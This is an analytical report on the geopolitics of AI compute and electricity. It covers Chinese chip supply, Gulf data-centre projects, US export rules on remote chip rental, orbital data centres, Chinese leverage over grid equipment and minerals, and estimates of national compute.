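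Several developments would show that China's chip supply was catching up:

- CXMT makes HBM faster than the forecast of 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028.
- Huawei resumes its plans to sell AI chips widely abroad, which would suggest that it can meet demand at home.
- Chinese developers choose Ascend chips for their largest training runs even when they can get Nvidia's.
- Huawei makes large AI chips with stacked logic at a good yield before 2030.

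An earlier sign may come from DeepSeek, which plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. If each chip uses as much power as Epoch AI projects for those in Horinger's next building, 1 GW would run about 560,000 of them, far more than the 320,000 that Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Satellite images could show the cooling equipment at such a site but could not confirm that the site was full of chips.

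## Whether data centres elsewhere can relieve a shortage at home

American companies already have chips and use data centres abroad to get power, land and investors' money. Chinese companies have power at home, but they use foreign data centres for access to chips that they cannot legally import. Foreign sites will probably do little to relieve the American power shortage before 2028. A US rule of November 2026 threatens the supply of rented chips that some Chinese companies rely on.

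### The Gulf's energy-for-chips bargain

The largest foreign project for American chips is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 GW, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. The deal therefore gives American companies investment from the Gulf in addition to electricity there.

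G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. It is building the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The first 200 MW were due to start in 2026. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company said that work never stopped during the war with Iran and that this part was nearly finished. But The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called its progress unclear in late October, and the rest of the campus was still only planned.

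The UAE doesn't have 5 GW of idle power. It used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which data centres took about 3 TWh. At full load the campus would add 44 TWh, a quarter of national consumption. Two power projects would cover 2 GW of that:

- A solar farm of 5.2 GW with 19 GWh of batteries should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, for $6.1 billion.
- A 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, intended for data centres, has $980 million of financing.

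The solar project costs about six times as much to build but needs no fuel. At 6% interest over 25 years, the $6.1 billion comes to about 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour before maintenance. That is a fifth of the 27 cents that Newkirk and colleagues calculated for off-grid solar in West Texas. The comparison is rough, since the UAE's grid can supply power on cloudy days and an off-grid site has to supply its own.

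The National argues that the UAE's real advantage is coordination, because state-backed companies plan the power plants, power lines and much of the demand together. But under the same system, American cloud companies with clean-energy targets can't sign their own contracts with wind or solar farms, because the UAE buys renewable power only through utility auctions.

Saudi Arabia's plans are larger and less advanced. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, wants 1.7 GW of data centres in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), Nebius, Humain's first foreign anchor customer, has signed only a preliminary agreement, for up to 50 MW from late 2027. Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, and sets aside 50 MW for an unnamed American client.

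Those 84 MW are 5% of the 1.7 GW target for 2027. Money is also a problem. Epoch AI's figures for other large sites imply a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so 1.7 GW would cost about $65 billion. Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for the data centre fund it is setting up. The fund could borrow against signed contracts, which is why Humain wants customers before it builds.

If Stargate UAE reached 1 GW and Humain 1.7 GW by 2028, their combined capacity would equal about a fifth of the 13 GW shortfall that Morgan Stanley expected for American data centres after workarounds. The relief would be smaller, because some of the capacity will serve customers in the region. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models.

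### Conditions on the chips

The UAE's access to chips depends on American permission, which could lapse within months. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), or BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most generous treatment. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in the UAE, but not to government agencies, G42 and its cloud division Core42, or eight American companies operating there.

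G42 and Core42 lose this status in April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the deadline for becoming American as 10 April. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. Incorporation in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake.

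Either change would damage part of G42's business. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal control over their data. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. The UAE has some leverage, though, as a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A renewal in exchange for more investment seems more likely than a cut-off, but a developer planning a site for 2028 can't be sure which will happen.

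### The war with Iran

Gulf data centres became military targets in the war that began in February 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

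The UAE now plans to build most of the campus as a network of smaller sites, according to the sources quoted by The Straits Times. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and, for the most sensitive data, caverns inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus makes it harder to destroy but removes some of its appeal, because every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

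Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their model of a 100 MW data centre to estimate the cost of the war. Before the war, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than one in the United States.

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | Yearly war insurance, as share of capital spending | UAE site's value compared with an American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
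| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The assumed insurance costs look low. One cited estimate put the price of war cover in the Gulf at $5 million per $100 million insured after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. If that bought a year's cover, a 100 MW site costing $3.8 billion would pay $190 million a year. Over twelve years, discounted at 6%, the premiums would come to about $1.6 billion before tax, nearly three times the cost of a year's delay. Such high prices probably won't last for twelve years, and a large company could carry some of the risk itself. But the figures suggest that insurance could hurt the Gulf more than slow construction does.

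The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf, affects data centres mainly by disrupting equipment supplies and funding. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle construction materials. Gulf power plants mostly burn fuel from the region, so a blocked strait threatens their supply less than it threatens the export income that pays for new data centres. In April, Epoch AI's Josh You judged that a prolonged crisis probably wouldn't derail AI construction worldwide but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment. Such a disruption to investment could affect American companies even if they never build in the region.

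### Other possible hosts

Few other countries can build data centres as quickly as the United States. The table gives estimates from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who ranked ten countries by how much the same data centre would be worth in each. They have only low to moderate confidence in the timelines outside the United States, and they did not study South-East Asia or Africa.

| Host | Estimated time to power | Rank of ten | Main limit |
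|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months before the war | 1 | Security, then chip licences |
| United States | 24 months | 2 | Grid connections |
| Finland and Canada | – | 3 and 4 | Transmission in Finland, rationed connections in Canada |
| India | 39 months by grid | 5 | Grid |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | – | Grid |
| South Korea | 40 months | – | Grid |
| Germany | 42 months | 10 | Grid |
| South-East Asia | – | – | Law, through chip licences |
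| Africa | – | – | Generation and capital |

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The main obstacle is delivering electricity to data centres rather than generating it, since the fall in EU demand since 2019 freed enough to run 11 GW of data centres all year. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of the German backlog in grid connections, and connections in parts of Britain take five years or more. High prices also matter, though less than delay. The IEA has found that heavy industry in the EU pays about twice the American price for electricity.

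Public programmes have been slow. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. A year later nobody had started building one. France has taken a more practical approach by identifying four sites near power stations where it promises almost immediate connection.

*The Nordic countries and Canada.* Finland processes permits in parallel and has surplus wind power. Its cold climate saves a 100 MW site about $60 million in cooling over the site's life compared with a hot climate. But Finland's power system is small, so a single 1 GW site would use about a tenth of the country's electricity, and transmission lines are already a bottleneck. Canada has a much larger supply, mostly hydropower, but provinces ration access to it. Quebec requires government approval for new customers above 5 MW, and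 in 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited large new connections to 1.2 GW in total until 2028.

Construction and labour are cheap in India, but transmission lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. The British company Colt opened a data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that India would rise from fifth place to second in their ranking if a typical project there finished a year sooner. India has instead offered foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100 MW site over $500 million. This is worth about as much to the developer as finishing a year sooner, but the Indian public pays for it.

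In South-East Asia, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have already attracted large numbers of AI chips. Electricity demand there is growing quickly, but since November the first constraint on companies without an American headquarters has been the need for a chip licence.

Africa generates very little electricity for its population. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 MW and might grow to 1 GW, nearly half of the country's peak demand. A developer building on that scale has to finance power plants and lines as well as computers, usually at higher interest rates than in richer countries. African governments may find it easier to rent computing from the Gulf.

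Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build data centres with a coalition of democracies instead of relying on the Gulf. The coalition would have plenty of generating capacity, but most of its members connect new sites to the grid more slowly than the United States does, so American companies could use only part of that electricity in the next two years. The coalition would help more in the 2030s, or sooner with customers whose privacy laws or need for quick answers require a local data centre anyway.

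### How Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Since late 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for delivery to a third country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, Mondaq reports. But Chinese companies found a legal gap, because the rules did not clearly forbid a Malaysian company from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far above what their economies would suggest.

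Import figures can't show how much of this computing Chinese customers used, because the data centres also serve others and some chips may later have been smuggled into China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that one Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use 32 Nvidia GB200 racks in Jakarta. The racks contain 2,304 chips, or about 5,800 H100-equivalents, compared with 81,000 at Huawei's Horinger campus.

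In 2025 about 75% of advanced AI compute was in the United States and 14% in China, which leaves 11% for all other countries. Even if Chinese companies had rented every chip in those countries, they would have added only about 80% to what China had at home. The true figure must have been much lower, since that 11% includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf. This estimate is rough, because the shares come from incomplete lists of known sites and the calculation leaves out any chips that Chinese companies rented inside the United States. A few large rentals could still matter a great deal to one developer, because foreign data centres offer Nvidia's newest chips and mature software.

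### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule meant to close the gap. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes its main control, which covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of about 20 other restricted countries.

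That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100's rating is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 1.5 kW each, they would need only about 1.1 MW of site power. INF Tech's Jakarta cluster would be more than seven times the threshold.

The rule also has several other parts:

- *Existing rentals.* Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chips installed years ago can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company.
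- *Customer checks.* Suppliers must ask who owns a data centre's customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.
- *Model training.* Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also necessary when remote access serves to train or supply models for the restricted companies.
- *Five more countries.* Exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements.
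- *Recommender systems.* Commercial systems that choose products or posts for users are exempt, which could leave Chinese shopping and social media companies a good deal of room.

A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. That might work for answering users' queries, but the rule counts chips together when data centres share computing work, so it would not allow a large training run across those sites. Enforcement depends largely on whether small cloud companies report their customers honestly. The US Commerce Department has threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

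The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that authority.

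If the rule holds, Chinese companies will depend more on chips they can install at home. American companies could gain access to a little more electricity abroad, because they can still ship chips to South-East Asia under the exemption, and data centres that lose Chinese tenants will have grid connections to offer.

### Data centres in orbit

Elon Musk proposes to get around the power shortage by putting data centres in space. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that space would be the most economical place for AI computing within 36 months (by February 2029), and perhaps within 30.

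A solar panel in a suitable orbit would produce five to seven times as much electricity as one on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,000 on the ground at noon under a clear sky, and the satellite is almost never in the dark. A panel rated at 1 kW on the ground would produce about 11,900 kWh a year in such an orbit, compared with 1,750 to 2,200 kWh on Earth at a capacity factor of 20% to 25%. The satellite also needs few batteries and no grid connection. But electricity is too small a part of the cost of AI computing for cheaper power alone to justify putting data centres in orbit. Deploying them would have to be faster than waiting for a grid connection, or they would have to cost little more than data centres on the ground.

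Whether data centres in orbit can relieve a shortage depends largely on launch costs. When Musk merged SpaceX with xAI in February, he described satellites that would provide 100 kW of computing per tonne. At that ratio, satellites providing 1 GW would weigh 10,000 tonnes. The table spreads the launch cost over five years, without interest.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost of 1 GW | Cost per year |
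|---|---|---|
| $1,500, about the list price of a full Falcon Heavy | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| $300 | $3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $200 | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |

Electricity for 1 GW of equipment on the ground costs $0.6 billion a year, so launch would have to cost about $300 per kilogram to match it. Google researchers designing an orbital system called Project Suncatcher suggested in 2025 that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. An orbital site would also save the $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt that a building costs, but it would need solar panels, radiators and a structure that can survive a launch. If satellites weighed twice as much as Musk assumes, the launch cost would double.

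Data centres in orbit can be cooled, but the weight of the equipment is the main difficulty. A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it has to radiate its heat. A radiator at 60°C that emits from both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre, ignoring heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth, so shedding 1 GW would take about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators. That is less than the roughly 3.3 square kilometres of solar panels needed to generate 1 GW at 22% efficiency. However, the cooling system also needs pumps and coolant pipes, which add weight and can leak.

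Repairs are harder to plan for. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about half of them. Technicians on the ground can replace a bad chip. Musk told Patel that most failures come early, so SpaceX could find them in tests before launch and the surviving chips would be reliable. Even if he is right, the owner of an orbital data centre can't replace the chips after four years and keep the power system, as the owner of one on the ground can.

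When Musk made his forecast, the start-up Starcloud had one H100 in orbit, and SpaceX's large rocket, Starship, had not yet delivered a working satellite. Ten months later, his companies' main computing site is still Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which continues to grow. In September Musk also urged other governments to build power plants for AI, which would make little sense if he expected data centres in orbit to relieve the shortage he predicts for 2027. Matching Colossus 2 in space would take about 95 launches of 100 tonnes each. It would also take more than a million H100-equivalents, which could otherwise be installed at whichever site on the ground has power first.

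## Whether energy equipment and fuel can be used as pressure

American AI companies buy Chinese batteries, some Chinese transformers and many products that contain Chinese minerals. If China cut off these supplies, the construction of American data centres would slow, but those already running would keep operating. China's spare electricity gives it no direct leverage over these companies, because they buy none of it.

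### Advantages and levers

A resource gives a country leverage over a rival if the country can deny it to that rival. China's yearly generation of 10,580 TWh benefits China but gives it no leverage over the United States, because no cable carries electricity across the Pacific. Gallium, a metal used in power electronics and some chips, adds little to China's own computing capacity but does give it leverage. China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), so buyers have almost no other source.

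How much pressure a supplier can apply depends on its market share, but also on how quickly the buyer can find another supplier and whether the buyer needs constant deliveries. A gas plant stops running soon after its fuel supply is cut off, whereas a transformer can work for decades once it is installed.

### What American data centres need from China

The import shares in the table are by value and cover the year to June 2026. They come from Rystad Energy, as reported in UA.News' *Rystad* (2026). The magnet share is less certain and comes from Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

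| Equipment or material | China's position | How soon others could replace it | Effect of a cut-off on running data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 3% of American imports | Two to four years for large units | None until a unit fails |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Under 1% of American imports | Soon, since other countries already supply nearly all imports | None until a unit fails |
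| Lithium-ion batteries | 50% of American imports | No other supplier is large enough | Small, since installed batteries last for years |
| Inverters | Two-thirds of world shipments in 2024 | Partly by 2028, as American factories expand | None until a unit fails |
| Solar panels | Largest producer | Other kinds of power plant can do the same job, but many take longer to build | None |
| Rare-earth magnets | 94% of world production | Probably several years | None directly |
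| Gallium | 99% of world supply in 2024 | More than a year | None directly |

Other figures for transformers look much higher than 3%. In Rzeczpospolita's *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*, Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University puts China's share of imports at up to 30% in some categories of transformers and switchgear. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* reports that imports of Chinese high-power transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. These figures are compatible with Rystad's if the Chinese units are cheap or belong to a few categories.

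American factories met only 20% of the country's demand for large transformers in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. If China supplied 3% of the imports that met the rest, it covered about 2.4% of demand. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates the overall shortage of power transformers in 2026 at about 15%, so a Chinese cut-off would somewhat worsen an existing shortage. The loss would be greatest among units above 100 MVA, each large enough for a site of roughly 100 MW, because data centre operators have turned to Chinese manufacturers for these units to save time.

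Replacement transformers would arrive slowly. Waits for the largest units reach four years, and pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports that a new Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia will not open until 2028. Some brokers dispute that there is a real shortage and blame buyers for considering too few suppliers, according to POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Urgent orders can also go by air. Hitachi Energy flew two transformers, each weighing over 80 tonnes, from Poland to Chicago for one data centre.

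America's most serious dependence on China is for batteries. China supplies 50% of American lithium-ion battery imports, South Korea 15% and Japan 13%. If China stopped selling and the other two doubled their sales, 22% of the imports would still be missing. *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a lobby group for American producers, puts China's share higher, at 59%, down from 71% in 2023. It also reports that China makes 99% of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, so battery factories in other countries may depend on China too.

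A battery embargo would hurt off-grid solar power and flexible demand, two of the quicker ways to avoid the wait for a grid connection in the United States. Companies would then have to rely more on gas turbines, which are scarce.

Inverters convert the output of solar panels and batteries for the grid. The declared value of Chinese inverter exports to the United States fell by 34% between 2022 and 2025. Rystad attributes the fall to an American tax credit that encouraged companies to assemble inverters in the United States, though the new factories may still use Chinese parts. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) puts China's share of production of essential grid components, including inverters and batteries, at 70% to 90%. That share is a poor measure of American dependence. China is the world's largest producer of circuit breakers, for example, but the United States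 buys few of them from China.

Minerals reach data centres inside other goods, such as graphite in batteries and magnets in motors and wind turbines, so cutting off supply would hit factories first, including those meant to replace Chinese equipment. Estimates of China's share of rare-earth refining range from about 70%, in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), to Freedom Bunker's 91%. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up in rare earths within ten months, but new refineries usually take longer than that.

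### What China has restricted

China has so far used minerals, magnets and battery technology as pressure, not transformers or inverters.

| Date | Chinese measure | American measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Wider chip controls shortly before |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, for buyers in every country | New tariffs |
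| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, plus controls on battery materials and technology | Threat of a 100% tariff and a ban on selling critical software |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the October rules and the December 2024 ban | Tariff and a new export rule put on hold |
| November 2026 | Suspensions extended into January 2027 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and a planned 20% tariff |

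The October 2025 rules, which reached furthest, would have required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission to sell goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the goods' value, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) explains. For a $30,000 piece of equipment, $30 of rare earths would have been enough. American controls already work similarly when they forbid a factory in Taiwan to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese company.

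China suspended these rules within a month. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), the United States in return withheld the threatened tariff and delayed its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended export controls to foreign companies half-owned by blacklisted ones.

The April 2025 licences stayed in force. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row before rising 75% between September and October 2025. A licensing system lets Beijing slow or speed up deliveries without announcing a ban.

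China has extended its suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other materials to 27 January. Sales to the American military remain forbidden. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. Such short extensions let China threaten to restore the controls during the next round of talks.

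### American limits on Chinese grid equipment

The United States has meanwhile begun to restrict its own purchases. On 26 August 2026, President Trump signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), an order that covers transformers, inverters, battery systems, circuit breakers, turbines and backup generators. It revives a 2020 order that President Biden revoked.

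The measure forbids a purchase only after the energy secretary has found both a link to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and an unacceptable risk, although headlines called it a ban. The definition covers China because it includes governments under an American arms embargo, though the text doesn't name China. The Department of Energy must publish detailed rules by 24 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026).

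The secretary may also order utilities to disconnect or remove installed equipment, after considering the effect on reliability. In that respect, the American order could go further than a Chinese embargo, which would leave working equipment in place.

The order's effect depends on how broadly the department defines a covered entity. Rystad warns that the rules could reach South Korean and Mexican manufacturers that use Chinese parts or capital, which are among the suppliers that would have to replace China. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect projects to cost more and take longer. American manufacturers, which would benefit from less foreign competition, support the order, according to T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in U.S. Citing ‘National Emergency’*. Strict rules could cause the same battery shortage for AI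 companies as a Chinese cut-off.

### The case for selective restrictions

Three months before the order, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and Carnegie Mellon University had warned against blanket bans. Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, in *Electrotech Moneyball*, argue that losing Chinese supplies would slow new construction over weeks and months, while hostile control of software could damage the grid at once. They therefore want the strictest rules for equipment that communicates and makes decisions:

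1. *Domestic control* for the most consequential parts, such as the software that manages a large battery.
2. *Purchases from allies* where Japan, South Korea, Europe or other partners can supply enough.
3. *Purchases from anywhere*, with safeguards, for simple goods such as battery cells.

A single product can fall into more than one group. Chinese battery cells have no network connection, so a buyer could run them with American control software. Solar panels need to come from allied suppliers at most, because they are passive and keep working after supplies are cut off. Benich and colleagues also worry more about the large inverters at power plants than about the small household ones that get most of the attention.

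FDD is a Washington institute that works only on national security and foreign policy. It treats China as an adversary, which makes its researchers' advice to keep buying some Chinese goods more persuasive. FDD takes no government money, but Emma Stewart, one of the three researchers, also leads the Idaho National Laboratory centre that published the estimate of 70% to 90%.

Phoebe Benich may be too optimistic about how quickly supply could recover. At the launch recorded in FDD's *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), she said that the United States could bring lost production home "over months". The written study calls reducing the dependence "the work of a decade", which fits much better with the waits for transformers and the lack of other large battery suppliers.

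### Remote access to grid equipment

A software attack could stop equipment that is already running. The evidence for this danger is strong on some points and weak on others.

- *Intrusions into American networks.* American officials have testified that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon gained lasting access to infrastructure networks, including energy systems. Beijing denies responsibility, although Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* notes that nobody has seriously challenged the American attribution.
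- *Access by design.* Manufacturers of modern inverters and batteries often keep a remote connection for repairs and updates. The same connection could let them change settings or shut a device down.
- *Unlisted radios.* Inspectors have found cellular radios missing from the specifications of Chinese port cranes, batteries and inverters. Benich and colleagues think poor record-keeping is a likelier explanation than deliberate spying.
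- *Attacks on control equipment.* In December 2025 Russian state hackers attacked the controls of more than 30 energy sites in Poland.

The claim that Beijing would order a manufacturer to disable American equipment is an inference. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, which shows that such an order is possible but doesn't show that anyone has given one. Trump's order likewise warns only that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors".

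The Polish attack also shows that hackers don't have to build a device to take control of it. Replacing Chinese equipment would close one route into the grid but leave the others open. Benich and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 20% of the American electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight.

Even a successful attack might not stop AI computing for long, because many data centres have backup generators and a training run can resume from its last saved point. Prolonged damage to the grid would be much more serious. But sabotage is a poor bargaining tool, because a specific threat would help the defenders find the weakness, and carrying it out could start a war.

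### Fuel

Neither the United States nor China can easily cut off the other's fuel. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and China mines most of the coal it burns.

America's Asian allies are more exposed. Krejsa points out in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that their power plants rely heavily on fuel that arrives by sea, which a blockade could stop. The greatest danger for AI is in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips and imports nearly all of its fuel. A blockade there would cut off the supply of new chips to American data centres but would not affect their electricity.

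Krejsa recommends nuclear plants, geothermal wells and batteries, which need little or no refuelling. Batteries would replace constant fuel deliveries. They may come from China, but a country has to buy them only once every several years.

### Comparison with chip controls

Mineral controls have worked faster than chip controls as a bargaining tool. China announced its broadest mineral controls on 9 October 2025 and had won concessions by early November. American chip controls began in 2022, and Chinese companies used stockpiles to soften the early effects. Equipment already in use keeps working under both kinds of control.

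However, China's gains were limited. The United States delayed one new rule and dropped a tariff that it had threatened only in response to the mineral controls. It kept its main chip restrictions, including the one on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A year later, Washington limited chip rentals abroad despite the threat. Beijing warned of countermeasures, according to a UBS analyst quoted by Freedom Bunker, but on 24 November, eight days after the rental rule, it extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

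The cost of export controls to the country that imposes them depends more on the product than on the country. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95% to almost nothing, partly because Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy its chips. China earns little from gallium and germanium, so it loses little revenue by withholding them. Batteries are a major Chinese export, which is probably one reason China still sells them to America.

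Both kinds of control push the other side towards self-sufficiency. Chinese developers are turning to Huawei's chips, and Western governments are paying for new mineral refineries. Neither side is likely to succeed soon. Freedom Bunker expects China to dominate rare earths until at least 2030, and China's chip supply will probably lag for at least as long. In the meantime, the American controls affect AI more directly because they withhold the computing capacity itself. A shortage of magnets or batteries reduces computing only if it delays a power supply and the developer can't find another.

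Mutual dependence gives both governments a reason for restraint. S&P Global expects rivalry to move towards "competitive interdependency", in which countries compete but still need each other's technology and markets. The 2025 truce supports this view, since each side had something the other wanted and both stepped back. But both governments are using the truce to find other suppliers, and the first to succeed will have less reason to show restraint.

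The next test comes in early 2027, when China's suspensions expire in January and the American deadline for licensing existing chip rentals falls in February.

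## How far more electricity leads to better frontier models

Extra electricity improves a country's best AI models only if the country has chips to use it and one developer controls enough of them. Even then, the effect is modest. On rough assumptions, a leading American developer that lost a fifth of its compute to a power shortage would lose about a month of progress. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models are only a few months behind, mainly because they can learn from the leaders.

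### How much compute each country has

Published counts range from a nearly eightfold American lead to a nearly threefold Chinese one, mostly because they measure different things. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. They searched company announcements and other public sources for large sites with AI chips. The 500 systems they found made up only 10% to 20% of world capacity, so a single missing site could shift the shares. They counted by location, so chips in Malaysia that serve a Chinese company don't count as Chinese.

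The size of the lead also depends on the number format. The American systems were about five times as powerful as the Chinese ones in 16-bit calculations, but nearly eight times as powerful in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000). H100-equivalents are based on each chip's speed in its fastest format, and the mostly newer chips in America gained much more speed from 8-bit numbers than those in China.

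*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) gives the opposite ranking, with 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" in China and 31% in the United States. It attributes these shares to CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, and cites CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). But The Hindu reported CAICT's shares as 52% for China and 19% for the United States, so the paper's figures may come from another edition. They are weak evidence in any case, because China's own National Data Administration now ranks the country second in the world, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

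The same agency says China had 1,590 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If the agency counts 16-bit calculations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports a later official figure of 1,882 exaflops, 6,000 times what the Top500 list of supercomputers shows for China. The multiple means little because operators join that list voluntarily and it ranks machines by 64-bit scientific calculations.

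The most detailed recent estimate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up chips by how Chinese companies got them.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
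| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

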